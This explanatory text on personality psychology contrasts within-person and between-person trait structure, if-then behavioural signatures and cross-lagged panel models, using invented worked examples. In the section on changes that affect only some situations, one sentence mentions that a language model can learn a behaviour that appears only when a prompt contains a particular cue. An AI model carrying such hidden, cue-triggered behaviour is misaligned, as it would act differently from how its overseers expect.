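The findings of Ringwald and colleagues and of Molenaar and Campbell can both be correct. Take four adjectives, two for agreeableness (*helpful* and *considerate*) and two for conscientiousness (*organised* and *hard-working*). Half of an invented population resembles Anna, for whom all four rise on good days and fall on bad ones. The other half resembles Ben, who on most days is either considerate or productive, but not both.

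| Correlation across days | Anna | Ben | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Helpful* and *considerate* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Organised* and *hard-working* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any adjective from one pair with any from the other | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Anna has one factor, on which all four adjectives load 0.71. Ben also has one factor, but the first pair of adjectives loads 0.71 on it and the second pair loads −0.71. The average correlations imply two uncorrelated factors, which psychologists would call agreeableness and conscientiousness, even though nobody in the population has two factors.

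Real people are unlikely to divide so neatly, but the same reasoning applies to them. Each person's correlations equal the average correlations plus that person's departures from them. These departures cancel out in the average whether they are large or small, so a good match between the average and the Big Five doesn't show how large they are. Recruiting more people makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't make the departures smaller. Kelderman and Molenaar also showed that a single factor model can fit pooled data very well even when people's loadings vary.

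A middle position is that people share a structure and depart from it to some extent. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment*, built this into a model. The covariance of person i's answers to the questions is

K_i = W′W + w_i′w_i + V

where W contains loadings that everyone shares, w_i is a single set of loadings peculiar to that person, and V is a table of error variances.

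They tested it on simulated data from 10 people who answered 20 questions on 30 occasions, and compared it with versions that left out one part or the other. The table shows the distance between the estimated and true correlations, from 0 (the same structure) to 1 (nothing in common).

| Version of the model | Unseen answers predicted correctly | Distance from the true structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
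| Shared loadings only | 79.0% | 0.257 |
| Personal loadings only | 91.6% | 0.530 |
| Both | 94.2% | 0.128 |

The version with only personal loadings predicted answers much better than the one with only shared loadings, but recovered people's structures much worse. So a model can predict someone's answers well and still misrepresent how that person's traits are organised. The simulation favoured the combined model because Chen and colleagues generated the data from both kinds of loadings. The purely personal version was also at a disadvantage, since one set of loadings per person can hardly represent the five simulated traits. The pilot study used real Big Five ratings and is better evidence. There, too, the combined model predicted responses better than its competitors.

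### Are the individual differences real?

Some of the differences among individual diaries must be due to chance, because 90 days is a short series for 30 items. If each of the five traits has six items, 360 of the 435 correlations are between items for different traits. Even if all 360 were truly zero for a student, about 18 would fall outside ±0.21 by chance, given a standard error of about 0.11. Averaging over 22 students reduces the standard error to about 0.02, so the average would match the Big Five better than the individuals did even if every student had the same structure. The weaker individual matches are therefore not in themselves evidence that the students differed.

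Longer series would help, and some diary studies now have them. *When our measurements are different every day* mentions three that average roughly 154 to 180 reports per person. In neighbouring fields, individuals differed by more than chance in their cognitive performance and in their symptoms of borderline personality disorder, so it would be surprising if Big Five states were an exception.

Low variance is a more interesting explanation, because it could produce different numbers of factors in people who have the same loadings. If somebody is equally curious on all 90 days, their openness items will have no shared variation, and a factor analysis will find at most four of the Big Five. A factor that varies only a little will look weak. If an item has a raw loading of 1 and an error variance of 1, its standardised loading is 0.71 when the factor has a variance of 1, but 0.30 when the factor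 has a variance of 0.1.

A large error variance weakens a factor in the same way, and agreeableness can be hard to measure from moment to moment. In a laboratory study, *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* used a scale with two items per trait and found a within-person consistency of 0.71 for extraversion but only 0.41 for agreeableness. If the two agreeableness items are equally good, 0.41 implies that they correlate at about 0.26. In a diary of 90 days, the estimate could then easily fall anywhere from 0.06 to 0.45, so some people would seem to have an agreeableness factor and others would not. (*How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* reports reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.83 for similar scales, but it calculated the reliability of change, which is a different quantity.)

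If one person's openness never varies and another's does, they differ in how much they fluctuate, but their states may still be organised in the same way. Counts of two, three or four factors can't distinguish between these two kinds of difference. The different patterns of loadings that Molenaar and Campbell found are harder to explain by low variance alone, although some of the differences could be sampling error.

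Rotation explains less, because it can't change the number of factors needed to reproduce a set of correlations. Borkenau and Ostendorf also rotated their results towards the Big Five, which gives any diary its best chance of matching and would make even random loadings look a little more like the target. The individual students still matched less well.

People can have the same factors even when their loadings really differ. Molenaar gives the example of several radar stations tracking aeroplanes. Each plane is a factor, and its signal at each station is a loading. The loadings change continuously as a plane moves, but it remains the same plane. Similarly, two people might both be more considerate on some days than on others, but one shows it by helping and the other by not interrupting. A questionnaire with items only about helping would detect the factor only in the first person.

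Rating habits affect one person's correlations only if they vary over time. Someone who always gives high ratings, or always exaggerates by the same proportion, has the same correlations as someone who doesn't. If a diarist agrees with everything more readily on some evenings than on others, unrelated adjectives will correlate. A daily shift with a variance of 0.25, added to uncorrelated ratings with a variance of 1, produces a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. Opposite adjectives can reveal this habit, because it raises *selfish* along with *considerate*. They are less useful for detecting the effect of a good mood, which may make people rate themselves as more considerate and less selfish whatever they did that day. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, by Anvari, Rensing and colleagues, cautions that response styles may bias repeated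 self-ratings.

Some questions don't apply on some days. Someone who spent Sunday alone can't meaningfully rate how helpful they were, but most diaries require a rating. *'Not Relevant' Response Options in Personality State Measures* (2023) reports an experiment comparing participants who could mark an item as not relevant with participants who had to rate it. The paper also notes that researchers often write state items for a particular study, so some disagreements between studies may come from differences in wording.

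Three of the students' diaries from 1998 show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. On the items for extraversion and agreeableness, a model with the same loadings for all three students was preferable to one with separate loadings. However, the students seemed to use some items differently, giving higher or lower ratings at the same level of the factor. The comparison assumed that each student had the two factors, and it included only three diaries, all without obvious trends, so it is weak evidence that people in general share a structure. But it suggests that a careful test can find more agreement than separate factor analyses do.

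### Agreeableness, conscientiousness and honesty

In the five-factor results, agreeableness and conscientiousness form separate factors within people, at least on average, so the days when people are most considerate are not simply the days when they work hardest. This counts against the idea that kindness, diligence and honesty all express one underlying goodness that rises and falls from day to day, because their items should then tend to form a single factor.

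Separate factors can still correlate. In each of those three students' diaries, agreeableness correlated with extraversion. Borkenau and Ostendorf could not detect such correlations because they used a kind of Procrustes rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated. A multilevel model can estimate them, but five factors can fit well whether the correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness is −0.3 or 0.5. They can also fit well in a population of people like Anna and people like Ben, where the average correlation is zero but no individual's correlation is.

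Unreliable scales make any such correlation look weaker than it is. With a reliability of 0.41 for agreeableness and, say, 0.6 for conscientiousness, a true correlation of 0.5 between the two states would appear as about 0.25. Mood could inflate the correlation, if people rate themselves more favourably on both when they are in a good mood.

Honesty is harder to study with these diaries because the Big Five has no separate honesty factor. The agreeableness items in *How Is Variety in Daily Life*, for instance, measure how empathic and trusting people have been in the past half hour, which is different from how truthful they have been. Columbus and Strandsbjerg, in *Personality states*, review research on states in both the Big Five and HEXACO, which does separate honesty–humility from agreeableness. They also find sizeable individual differences in how states depend on the situation. To learn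 whether someone is kinder on more honest days, researchers would need to ask about truth-telling and kindness separately, and often enough to calculate the correlation for each person. Self-ratings would be a particular problem, since someone who has been dishonest during the day may also be dishonest in the diary.

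## Stable patterns of behaviour across situations

In *Personality and Assessment*, the psychologist Walter Mischel (1968) challenged the idea of broad traits, because people who are more honest or aggressive than others in one situation often aren't in another. He wanted psychologists to study situations as well, especially what a situation means to the person in it.

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested schoolchildren's honesty in different settings and found little consistency from one setting to another, as did several other studies. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe the typical correlation as low but above zero. This is a between-person correlation, which would be high if the children who cheat most on an arithmetic test also cheat most in the playground.

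Defenders of traits responded by averaging over many situations. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between an average over 20 situations and an average over 20 others:

20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

People can differ reliably in how honest they are overall, even though their honesty in one situation poorly predicts their honesty in another. Mischel and Shoda accept this and consider averages across situations very useful. But they object that averaging treats all variation between situations as error, when some of it may be a stable characteristic of the person.

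### The summer camp study

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested this in *Intra-individual stability in the organization and patterning of behavior* (1994). Observers watched children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The children had emotional disturbances, according to Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*.

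Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. To find distinctions that mattered to the children, the camp researchers asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and analysed the qualifications they used, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two distinctions stood out: whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with another child or an adult. The researchers then chose five situations:

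- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult punished the child with "time out" from the group's activity
- another child made friendly contact
- an adult praised the child

For each kind of behaviour, they calculated how often a child responded that way in each situation, and converted this into a standard score:

z = (child's rate − average rate in that situation) / standard deviation in that situation

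This removes differences between situations that affect everyone, such as most children being more aggressive when teased than when praised. A child's five scores form a profile. The researchers calculated each profile twice, from two separate sets of encounters. The profile's stability is the correlation between the two versions across the five situations. If children's departures from their own averages were only noise, the average stability across children would be zero.

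The table gives the average stability for all five situations and for the three unpleasant ones alone.

| Behaviour | Five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | – | 0.32 |

The researchers could not calculate the missing figure because only one child all summer reacted to praise with physical aggression.

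These averages are good evidence of stable patterns in verbal aggression and compliance, but much weaker evidence of one in prosocial talk, the closest of the five to kindness. We can't infer much from any one child's figure, because it is a correlation over five points, with a standard error of about 0.5 if the child had no stable pattern. With three points, about 29% of correlations would be above 0.9 or below −0.9 by chance, so the second column deserves less weight than the first.

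Mischel and Shoda found something similar when they reanalysed observations of 63 college students in settings such as classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent from one situation to another than students who didn't. But the first group's profiles of conscientiousness across situations had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost none. People who call themselves consistent may mean that they are conscientious about the same things every time.

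### Two children with the same average

Psychologists call a stable profile like this an if-then signature. For example, *if* an adult warns this child, *then* the child becomes aggressive. The invented scores below are for verbal aggression, with 0 as the camp's average in each situation.

| Situation | Carl, first set | Carl, second set | Dora, first set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer teases | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
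| Adult warns | 1.8 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Peer makes friendly contact | −0.8 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Adult praises | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Adult punishes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

Carl and Dora are equally aggressive on average, so a questionnaire about general aggression might not distinguish them. But Carl is aggressive mainly when adults warn him, and Dora mainly when other children are friendly. Carl's two profiles correlate at 0.92, while his first profile correlates with Dora's at −1.

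Two real campers differed in much the same way. Child 9's verbal aggression was more than two standard deviations above the camp's average after an adult's warning, and below average when another child made friendly contact. Child 28 was most aggressive in response to friendly contact. The stability of their profiles was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28.

### How a stable system can produce variable behaviour

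Mischel and Shoda explain signatures with a theory they call the cognitive-affective processing system. The system contains five types of mental unit:

- encodings, the categories in which someone understands themselves, other people and events
- expectancies and beliefs
- affects, meaning feelings and emotional reactions
- goals and values
- competencies and plans for regulating one's own behaviour

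Features of a situation activate some of these units. Those units activate or inhibit others, and eventually the person acts on a plan. For example, someone waiting for medical test results may notice a worrying detail and interpret it as a threat to their health. This makes them anxious, so they look for more worrying details. If they also believe they can't control the outcome, they become even more anxious and start to behave defensively.

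People differ in how readily each unit becomes active and in how strongly the units are connected. The connections are relatively stable, although learning, development and biochemical changes can alter them. Different situations activate different units. One person may be irritated when others ignore her, and another when strangers tell him personal stories. Both can be irritable in some situations and pleasant in others without a change in personality.

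Mischel and Shoda illustrated this by simulating 100 people in 15 situations, one for each pair of six possible features. The features fed into four units, each of which switched on if its total input was positive. These fed into a fifth unit, which represented friendly behaviour. The people differed only in the strengths of their connections, which Mischel and Shoda drew at random from a normal distribution. They also added some random noise to behaviour.

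They published the connection strengths for one simulated person, so we can follow the calculation. Leaving out the noise, a situation with features 3 and 4 switches on this person's first, third and fourth units, and the input to friendly behaviour is

0.20 + 1.07 + 0.55 = 1.82

A situation with features 5 and 6 switches on the second and fourth units instead. The second unit inhibits friendliness, so the input is

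−0.56 + 0.55 = −0.01

The person is friendly in the first situation and indifferent in the second, with exactly the same connections.

When all 100 simulated people went through the 15 situations twice, their profiles had an average stability of 0.66, and 90 of the 100 had a stability above 0.20. This is weak evidence about real people, because Mischel and Shoda kept everyone's connections fixed and, as they acknowledge, the size of the coefficients depends on how much noise they added. Some of the simulated people were also friendlier than others on average, although no unit in the model represented a general tendency to be friendly. A difference in averages is therefore not enough to show that people have such a tendency as a separate component.

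The theory's flexibility is also a weakness, because with enough units and connections, someone could construct a network to fit almost any profile after the fact. To test the theory, researchers need to predict a person's behaviour in situations they haven't yet observed.

### Why averages still matter

Trait psychologists also have strong evidence. In 2001 William Fleeson proposed describing a trait by a density distribution, which shows how often a person is at each level of a state. A fairly extraverted person might usually score 5 out of 7, often 4 or 6, and occasionally 1. *New Directions in the Conceptualization and Assessment of Personality* (Sosnowska, Kuppens and colleagues, 2020) describes the studies behind this proposal. Participants rated their Big Five states five times a day, for 13 days in one study and about 20 days in two others.

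Each person's behaviour varied a great deal. *How Stable, Really?* summarises later work by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher, who found more variation within people than between them, and wrote that the typical individual "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". The amount each person varied was fairly stable. When Fleeson randomly split each person's reports into two halves, the standard deviations of the halves had correlations between 0.55 and 0.90.

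Averages can be very stable even when single moments are not. Suppose 40% of the variance in a state lies between people. Reports from two randomly chosen moments then correlate at 0.4 across people. But if each person gives five reports a day for 13 days, and the reports are independent, the averages of two such sets of 65 reports correlate at about 0.98.

In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average level of neurotic experiences correlated at 0.96 from one week to the next, while their variability correlated at 0.69. These older adults also varied less than the people Fleeson and Gallagher studied, at least in their experiences. Differences between people accounted for 54% to 67% of the variance in experiences and 31% to 55% of the variance in behaviour. In *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, Larsen analysed 3,512 reports from 42 people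 and likewise found that single responses were rarely very consistent across situations, but average levels usually were.

Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme developed these ideas into whole trait theory. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* summarises its central claim that a trait is a distribution of states, with both an average and a spread. The theory also includes processes meant to explain the distribution. One process draws people back towards their typical behaviour, for example through habit or genetic influences, while reactions to situations push them away from it. In 2007 Fleeson studied these reactions by relating people's states to characteristics of their situations. He found that states changed predictably with the situation and that people differed in how theirs changed.

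Whole trait theory is therefore compatible with if-then signatures, and the two approaches are useful for different predictions. Carl's average of 0.4 is good for predicting how much trouble he will cause over a summer, but his signature is better for predicting what will happen when an adult warns him this afternoon.

### Testing whether the patterns are reliable

Newer studies measure signatures as *contingencies*, meaning how strongly a person's state depends on some quality of the situation. A simplified version of an equation in *Assessing Personality States* makes this precise. Person i's state at time t is

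p_it = a_i + (β + u_i) · s_it + e_it

where a_i is a constant for that person, s_it is how far the situation has some quality (such as conflict), and e_it is everything else. The effect of that quality on the average person is β, and u_i is how far person i departs from it. If u_i were zero for everybody, people would have no signatures of this kind.

*Individual Differences in Contingencies Between Situation Characteristics and Personality States* (Kuper, Breil and colleagues, 2022) combined five studies of everyday life, with 952 participants and 32,052 reports. Participants rated their Big Five states and eight qualities of their situations, including duty, adversity and sociality. The contingencies, meaning how a person's states varied with these qualities, differed substantially between people. Their average reliability was 0.47, and their average stability over a short period was 0.43.

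A reliability of 0.47 is modest, but each participant contributed only about 34 reports, which is few for estimating how strongly one variable depends on another. Twice as many reports should raise the reliability to about 0.64. The small number of reports doesn't explain the stability of 0.43 as easily, because that figure comes from a model that already corrects for measurement error. People's contingencies seem to change considerably even over short periods, and they are much less stable than the weekly averages of the older adults. *Idiographic Traits* similarly found that the structure of an individual's personality was consistent over time for some people but not for others.

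Self-report is another problem. *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, the German Research Foundation's description of a project it funds and Kuper leads, acknowledges that nearly all earlier work on contingencies relied on a single method, often self-report. If the same person rates both the situation and their own state, a bad mood could bias both ratings and create a false link between them.

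*Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions* deals with part of this problem by showing everyone the same situations. In two online studies, 622 and 818 people reported their states in response to 62 pictures or 62 videos filmed from a first-person perspective. People again differed considerably in which situations affected them and how, and these differences can't be due only to people living different lives. However, the participants rated their own states, and reacting to a video of an argument may differ from being in one.

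Big Five scores were of little use for predicting these reactions. Interactions between specific traits and specific qualities of the situation were very small or absent. Kuper and colleagues also found only weak and inconsistent links between contingencies and traits. Low reliability would weaken such links, but a true correlation of 0.3 would still appear as about 0.2. So we probably have to observe a person in several situations to find out which ones make them unkind.

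### Changes that affect only some situations

Signatures help show whether a change in behaviour transfers, meaning whether it spreads beyond the situations in which somebody learned it. Suppose a counsellor teaches Carl to stay calm when adults warn him, and his score in that situation falls from 1.8 to 0. His average across the five situations falls from 0.4 to 0.04, just as it would if his score had fallen by 0.36 in every situation. Somebody who looked only at the average might conclude that Carl had become less aggressive in general, when he still reacts just as badly to teasing.

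In Mischel and Shoda's theory, the number of situations a change affects depends on which connections it alters. In the simulated person from earlier, the second unit inhibits friendliness. Removing the connection from feature 5 to that unit makes the person friendlier in only three of the 15 situations, while removing the connection from the unit to friendly behaviour has an effect in seven. For a real person, the first change might be like learning that one colleague's sarcasm is harmless, and the second like no longer becoming cold when they feel insulted.

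Mischel and Shoda warn that therapy aimed only at a problem behaviour or its immediate trigger may leave the underlying reactions intact, so a similar situation can set them off again. A language model can also learn a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue.

People's behaviour can also change because their circumstances do. Jack Wright and colleagues measured how often children had various social experiences and how they reacted to them. Some children's overall behaviour changed by similar amounts even though their experiences and reactions had changed in opposite directions. For example, if a boy's classmates tease him ten times a week and he lashes out half the time, he lashes out five times a week. If they start teasing him twenty times a week and he lashes out a quarter of the time, the total is still five, although he has become much calmer. It would also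 be five if they teased him only five times and he lashed out every time.

Kindness can be equally specific to the situation. Mischel and Shoda describe how a man who is very sensitive to rejection may be more caring than most people when he is courting a partner or about to lose her, but more coercive than most when she pays attention to someone else. If he became even more attentive during courtship, his average kindness would rise, but his partner might be no safer when he was jealous.

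## Statistical models that separate the two levels

A researcher who measures the same people repeatedly can test whether someone tends to be kinder than usual after being more honest than usual. The scores also reflect lasting differences between people, which the researcher has to separate out first. Psychologists disagree about how to do this, and the choice of model can change the size and even the sign of an estimated effect.

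### Centring on each person's average

Suppose that Eva and Frank rate their honesty and kindness on three days.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eva's honesty | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Eva's kindness | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Frank's honesty | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Frank's kindness | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In a regression that ignores who gave which rating, kindness rises by 0.71 points for every extra point of honesty. Yet Eva and Frank each lose a point of kindness for every point of honesty they gain. Person-mean centring recovers this pattern by subtracting each person's own average from their scores. Eva's honesty scores become −1, 0 and 1, and her kindness scores become 1, 0 and −1. Frank's centred scores are the same, so a regression on the centred scores has a slope of −1.

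Fixed-effects regression, which economists use widely, gives the same result. Let H_it and K_it be the honesty and kindness of person i at time t:

K_it = a_i + β·H_it + e_it

Here a_i contains everything that adds a constant amount to this person's kindness, such as their upbringing. Averaging the equation over the person's days and subtracting the result gives

K_it − K̄_i = β·(H_it − H̄_i) + (e_it − ē_i)

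where a bar marks a person's average. Because a_i has dropped out, the researcher doesn't need to measure anyone's upbringing. The disadvantage is that all the information about differences between people drops out too. Someone whose honesty never varies contributes nothing to β.

Many psychologists prefer multilevel models, which treat the a_i as random draws from a distribution. *A Multilevel Framework for Understanding Relationships Among Traits, States, Situations and Behaviours* (Nezlek, 2007) recommends these over running a separate regression for each person and then analysing the coefficients, because that approach ignores the error from sampling only some of a person's occasions. But a simple multilevel model assumes that a_i is unrelated to honesty. If honest people are usually kinder, this assumption is false, and the estimated slope mixes the within-person and between-person slopes.

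In 1978 the economist Yair Mundlak showed that adding each person's average as a second predictor solves this problem:

K_it = c + β_w·H_it + δ·H̄_i + u_i + e_it

Now β_w is the fixed-effects slope, and δ is the between-person slope minus the within-person slope. For Eva and Frank, β_w is −1 and the between-person slope is 1, so δ is 2. A researcher can report both slopes from one model.

Centring on observed averages gives biased estimates in short series when a person's earlier score is one of the predictors. The average includes the scores being predicted, so one high score makes the others look low by comparison. Suppose that 30% of any deviation from a person's average carries over to the next occasion. With only three occasions, fixed-effects regression would estimate the carry-over as −35%, however many people took part. Models for short series therefore usually treat the person's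 average as an unobserved variable.

### The classic cross-lagged panel model

A panel study measures the same people on a few occasions, called waves, which are often a year or more apart. For decades, psychologists have mostly analysed such data with the cross-lagged panel model:

K_it = c_K + φ_K·K_i(t−1) + γ_K·H_i(t−1) + d_it

H_it = c_H + φ_H·H_i(t−1) + γ_H·K_i(t−1) + g_it

The coefficients φ measure how well each variable predicts itself one wave later. The cross-lagged effect γ_K shows whether, among people who were equally kind last year, those who were more honest then are kinder this year. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles on reciprocal relations, over 90% of which used this model. Only two waves were available in 39% of the studies.

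*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) is the best-known criticism. It showed that the model fails when traits are partly stable, because it has no term for a person's usual level. If φ_K is 0.5 and honesty has no effect, the model predicts that only about 3% of a person's advantage in kindness remains after five waves. Everyone would drift back to the same group average, but in reality some people stay kinder than others for decades.

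An invented population shows what happens to the cross-lagged effects. Honesty and kindness each have a variance of 1, half from lasting differences between people and half from deviations that are new at every wave. People's usual levels of honesty and kindness correlate at 0.6, but the deviations are unrelated to each other and to anything earlier. Nobody's honesty affects their kindness.

Kindness then correlates with itself at 0.5 from one wave to the next. Honesty and kindness correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, both within a wave and across waves. The standard formula for a regression with two predictors gives

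γ_K = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.16

By symmetry, γ_H is also 0.16. In a study of 500 people, the standard error would be about 0.04, so a researcher would confidently report that honesty and kindness reinforce each other.

The false effect appears because one year's kindness is only a rough guide to someone's usual kindness. Suppose two people were equally kind last year but one was more honest. The more honest one is probably kinder in general, so she was probably less kind than usual last year. She is likely to return to her higher average this year, and the increase shows up in the model as an effect of her honesty.

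The error can also hide a real effect. If one extra point of honesty reduced a person's kindness at the next wave by 0.2, the classic model would estimate an effect of about +0.05.

### Adding a random intercept

Hamaker and colleagues proposed giving each person a lasting level on each variable, called a random intercept:

H_it = μ_Ht + I_Hi + h_it

K_it = μ_Kt + I_Ki + k_it

Here μ is the group average at that wave, I is the person's lasting distance from it, and h and k are the person's deviations from their own expected scores. The lagged effects then apply only to the deviations:

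k_it = φ_K·k_i(t−1) + γ_K·h_i(t−1) + d_it

The equation for h has the same form. The random intercepts may correlate with each other, which represents the tendency of honest people to be kind, but the model assumes they are unrelated to the deviations. If the intercepts have no variance, the model reduces to the classic model.

The random-intercept model requires at least three waves. With two waves, the classic model fits the invented population perfectly, so its error would go undetected. A third wave would reveal the error, because the classic model implies that kindness should correlate with itself at only 0.27 between the first and third waves, whereas the actual correlation is still 0.5. The random-intercept model would then correctly estimate both cross-lagged effects as zero.

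How much the two models differ in practice depends partly on how stable the variables are. In a study of teenagers in Tokyo, Usami estimated that lasting differences accounted for 25% of the variance in depressive symptoms at age 10, 55% in sleep duration and 75% in body mass index. Usami also applied both models to data on how much smoking 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota saw in films and how much they smoked, and the cross-lagged effects differed in size, statistical significance and sign.

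In other data, the cross-lagged effects hardly change. *A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)* (2017) fits both models to three waves of data on the antisocial behaviour and reading of 405 children. These are the standardised effects from the first wave to the second:

| Effect | Classic model | Random-intercept model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antisocial behaviour on itself | 0.44 | 0.12 |
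| Reading on itself | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Reading on antisocial behaviour | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Antisocial behaviour on reading | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Most of what looked like carry-over from one wave to the next was lasting differences between children. The random-intercept model fitted better, but its estimates were much less precise. The standard error of the unstandardised effect of reading on antisocial behaviour rose from 0.10 to 0.46, so these data could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

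### Separating common traits and states

Panel models usually treat honesty or kindness as a single score. The common and unique trait-state (CUTS) model, which Hamaker, Schuurman and Zijlmans proposed in their paper on mountains and waves, instead uses the separate items of a questionnaire. For one factor, person i's answer to item j at time t is

y_ijt = m_jt + λ_j·T_i + u_ij + κ_j·S_it + e_ijt

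where m_jt is the item's average at that time. The other four terms are independent sources of variance. The shares below are invented, for the item *considerate*.

| Source | Meaning | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common trait, λ_j·T_i | How agreeable the person usually is | 0.30 |
| Unique trait, u_ij | A lasting tendency to answer this item higher or lower than the others | 0.25 |
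| Common state, κ_j·S_it | How much more or less agreeable the person is than usual | 0.15 |
| Unique state, e_ijt | Whatever affects only this answer on this occasion | 0.30 |

Two items with these shares would correlate at 0.45 in a survey, because the common trait (0.30) and the common state (0.15) both contribute. People's lasting levels on the two items would correlate at 0.30/0.55 ≈ 0.55, and their deviations from those levels at 0.15/0.45 ≈ 0.33.

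The unique traits matter because people can interpret a word in their own way for years. If someone always rates himself low on *considerate* but not on other agreeableness items, an ordinary factor analysis of one survey would treat this stable peculiarity as error.

Researchers can compare λ with κ to answer Cattell's question of whether the factors are the same at both levels. The basic model doesn't estimate whether one state leads to another.

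### Dynamic models for long series

With dozens of reports per person, researchers can let the lagged effects themselves differ between people. Dynamic structural equation models do this by combining a time series model for each person with a multilevel model for the population. A simple version is

K_it = μ_i + k_it

k_it = φ_i·k_i(t−1) + γ_i·h_i(t−1) + d_it

φ and γ have subscripts because each person has their own carry-over and cross-lagged effect. Each person also has their own average, μ_i, and their own variance of d_it, which measures how strongly new events disturb their kindness.

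This separates people who would otherwise look identical. Suppose γ is zero for two people. One has a carry-over of 0.8 and a disturbance variance of 0.36, and the other has a carry-over of 0 and a disturbance variance of 1. Both have a total variance of 1, but the first has long spells of kindness and unkindness, while the second changes unpredictably from one report to the next.

The model estimates the distribution of the personal coefficients in the population. If γ_i is normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, extra honesty tends to precede extra kindness, but the relation is negative in about 31% of people. Estimates for individuals are less certain. When a person has provided few reports, the model pulls their estimates towards the population mean, which usually makes them more accurate but also makes unusual people look more typical than they are.

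### The dispute over panel models

Some researchers still defend the classic model. In *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research*, Orth, Clark and colleagues (2021) compared seven models in ten samples of 326 to 8,259 people, using low self-esteem and depression as a test case. Only the classic and random-intercept models produced proper solutions in every sample. Four of the other five failed to do so in 40% to 70% of samples, even in their most constrained versions. The random-intercept model fitted better than the classic one, but the classic model's cross-lagged effects were more consistent across samples.

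Orth and colleagues argue that the two models test different effects. The classic model tests whether people with lower self-esteem than others later become more depressed relative to others, and the random-intercept model tests whether people become more depressed after their self-esteem falls below its usual level. They recommend the classic model for between-person effects and the random-intercept model for within-person effects.

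The distinction between the questions is useful, but consistent results are weak evidence for the classic model, because stable differences between people could produce a similar false effect in every sample. In the invented population, the classic model's estimate of 0.16 correctly predicts that, among people who were equally kind last year, the more honest ones will be kinder this year. But it does not measure a causal effect of honesty, either between people or within them.

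The false effect is also as large as many published ones. Orth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 77 longitudinal studies in which low self-esteem predicted later depression with a standardised effect of −0.16, and depression predicted later self-esteem with an effect of −0.08. Nearly all such studies used the classic model. In one study that used both models, the effect of self-esteem on depression was significant in both, but the reverse effect was significant only in the classic model. So the classic model's results aren't always wrong, and researchers can learn something by comparing them with another model's.

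Critics of the cross-lagged panel model think it misleads too often to be worth using. Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False* (2020) criticised the model using data from Orth and colleagues, and said that psychologists had ignored similar criticism since 1980. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, showed with simulated data that under realistic assumptions the model is very likely to find effects that do not exist and can underestimate real ones.

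*The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested this with real data. It applied the classic model to randomly selected pairs of variables with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70 from a large longitudinal study. The model found significant effects in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in the published literature. Some of those variables may really affect each other, but a significant result is poor evidence of a causal effect if nearly any two correlated variables produce one.

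Lucas's opponents mostly object to treating the random intercept as the automatic remedy. Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2022), in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects*, distinguish two ways to deal with confounders, which are variables that influence both things being studied. A researcher can measure and control for the confounders, or use a model with unobserved variables, which works only if its assumptions about those variables' influence are correct.

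The random-intercept model assumes that a stable influence adds the same amount at every wave. Suppose a supportive marriage adds one point to someone's kindness each year, and half of any gain carries over to the next. The total contribution is 1 point in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, and it approaches 2. The dynamic panel model from economics can represent this growth, which a random intercept can't, because it puts the stable influence inside the lagged equation. If the marriage had begun long before the first wave, its contribution would already be close to 2 and the two models would give nearly the same results. Usami considers both models strong candidates and suggests estimating more than one to see whether the conclusions hold.

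Lüdtke and Robitzsch instead favour a classic model with additional earlier waves as predictors. In the invented population, adding a second earlier wave of both variables only divides the false effect between the two years. The estimated effect of last year's honesty falls from 0.16 to 0.08, but honesty two years ago also gets an effect of 0.08. Controlling for whatever makes honest people kind would remove both effects, if researchers knew what it was and measured it well. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that this remains a reasonable approach in many studies. The argument is most convincing when a field already has a good idea of the main confounders.

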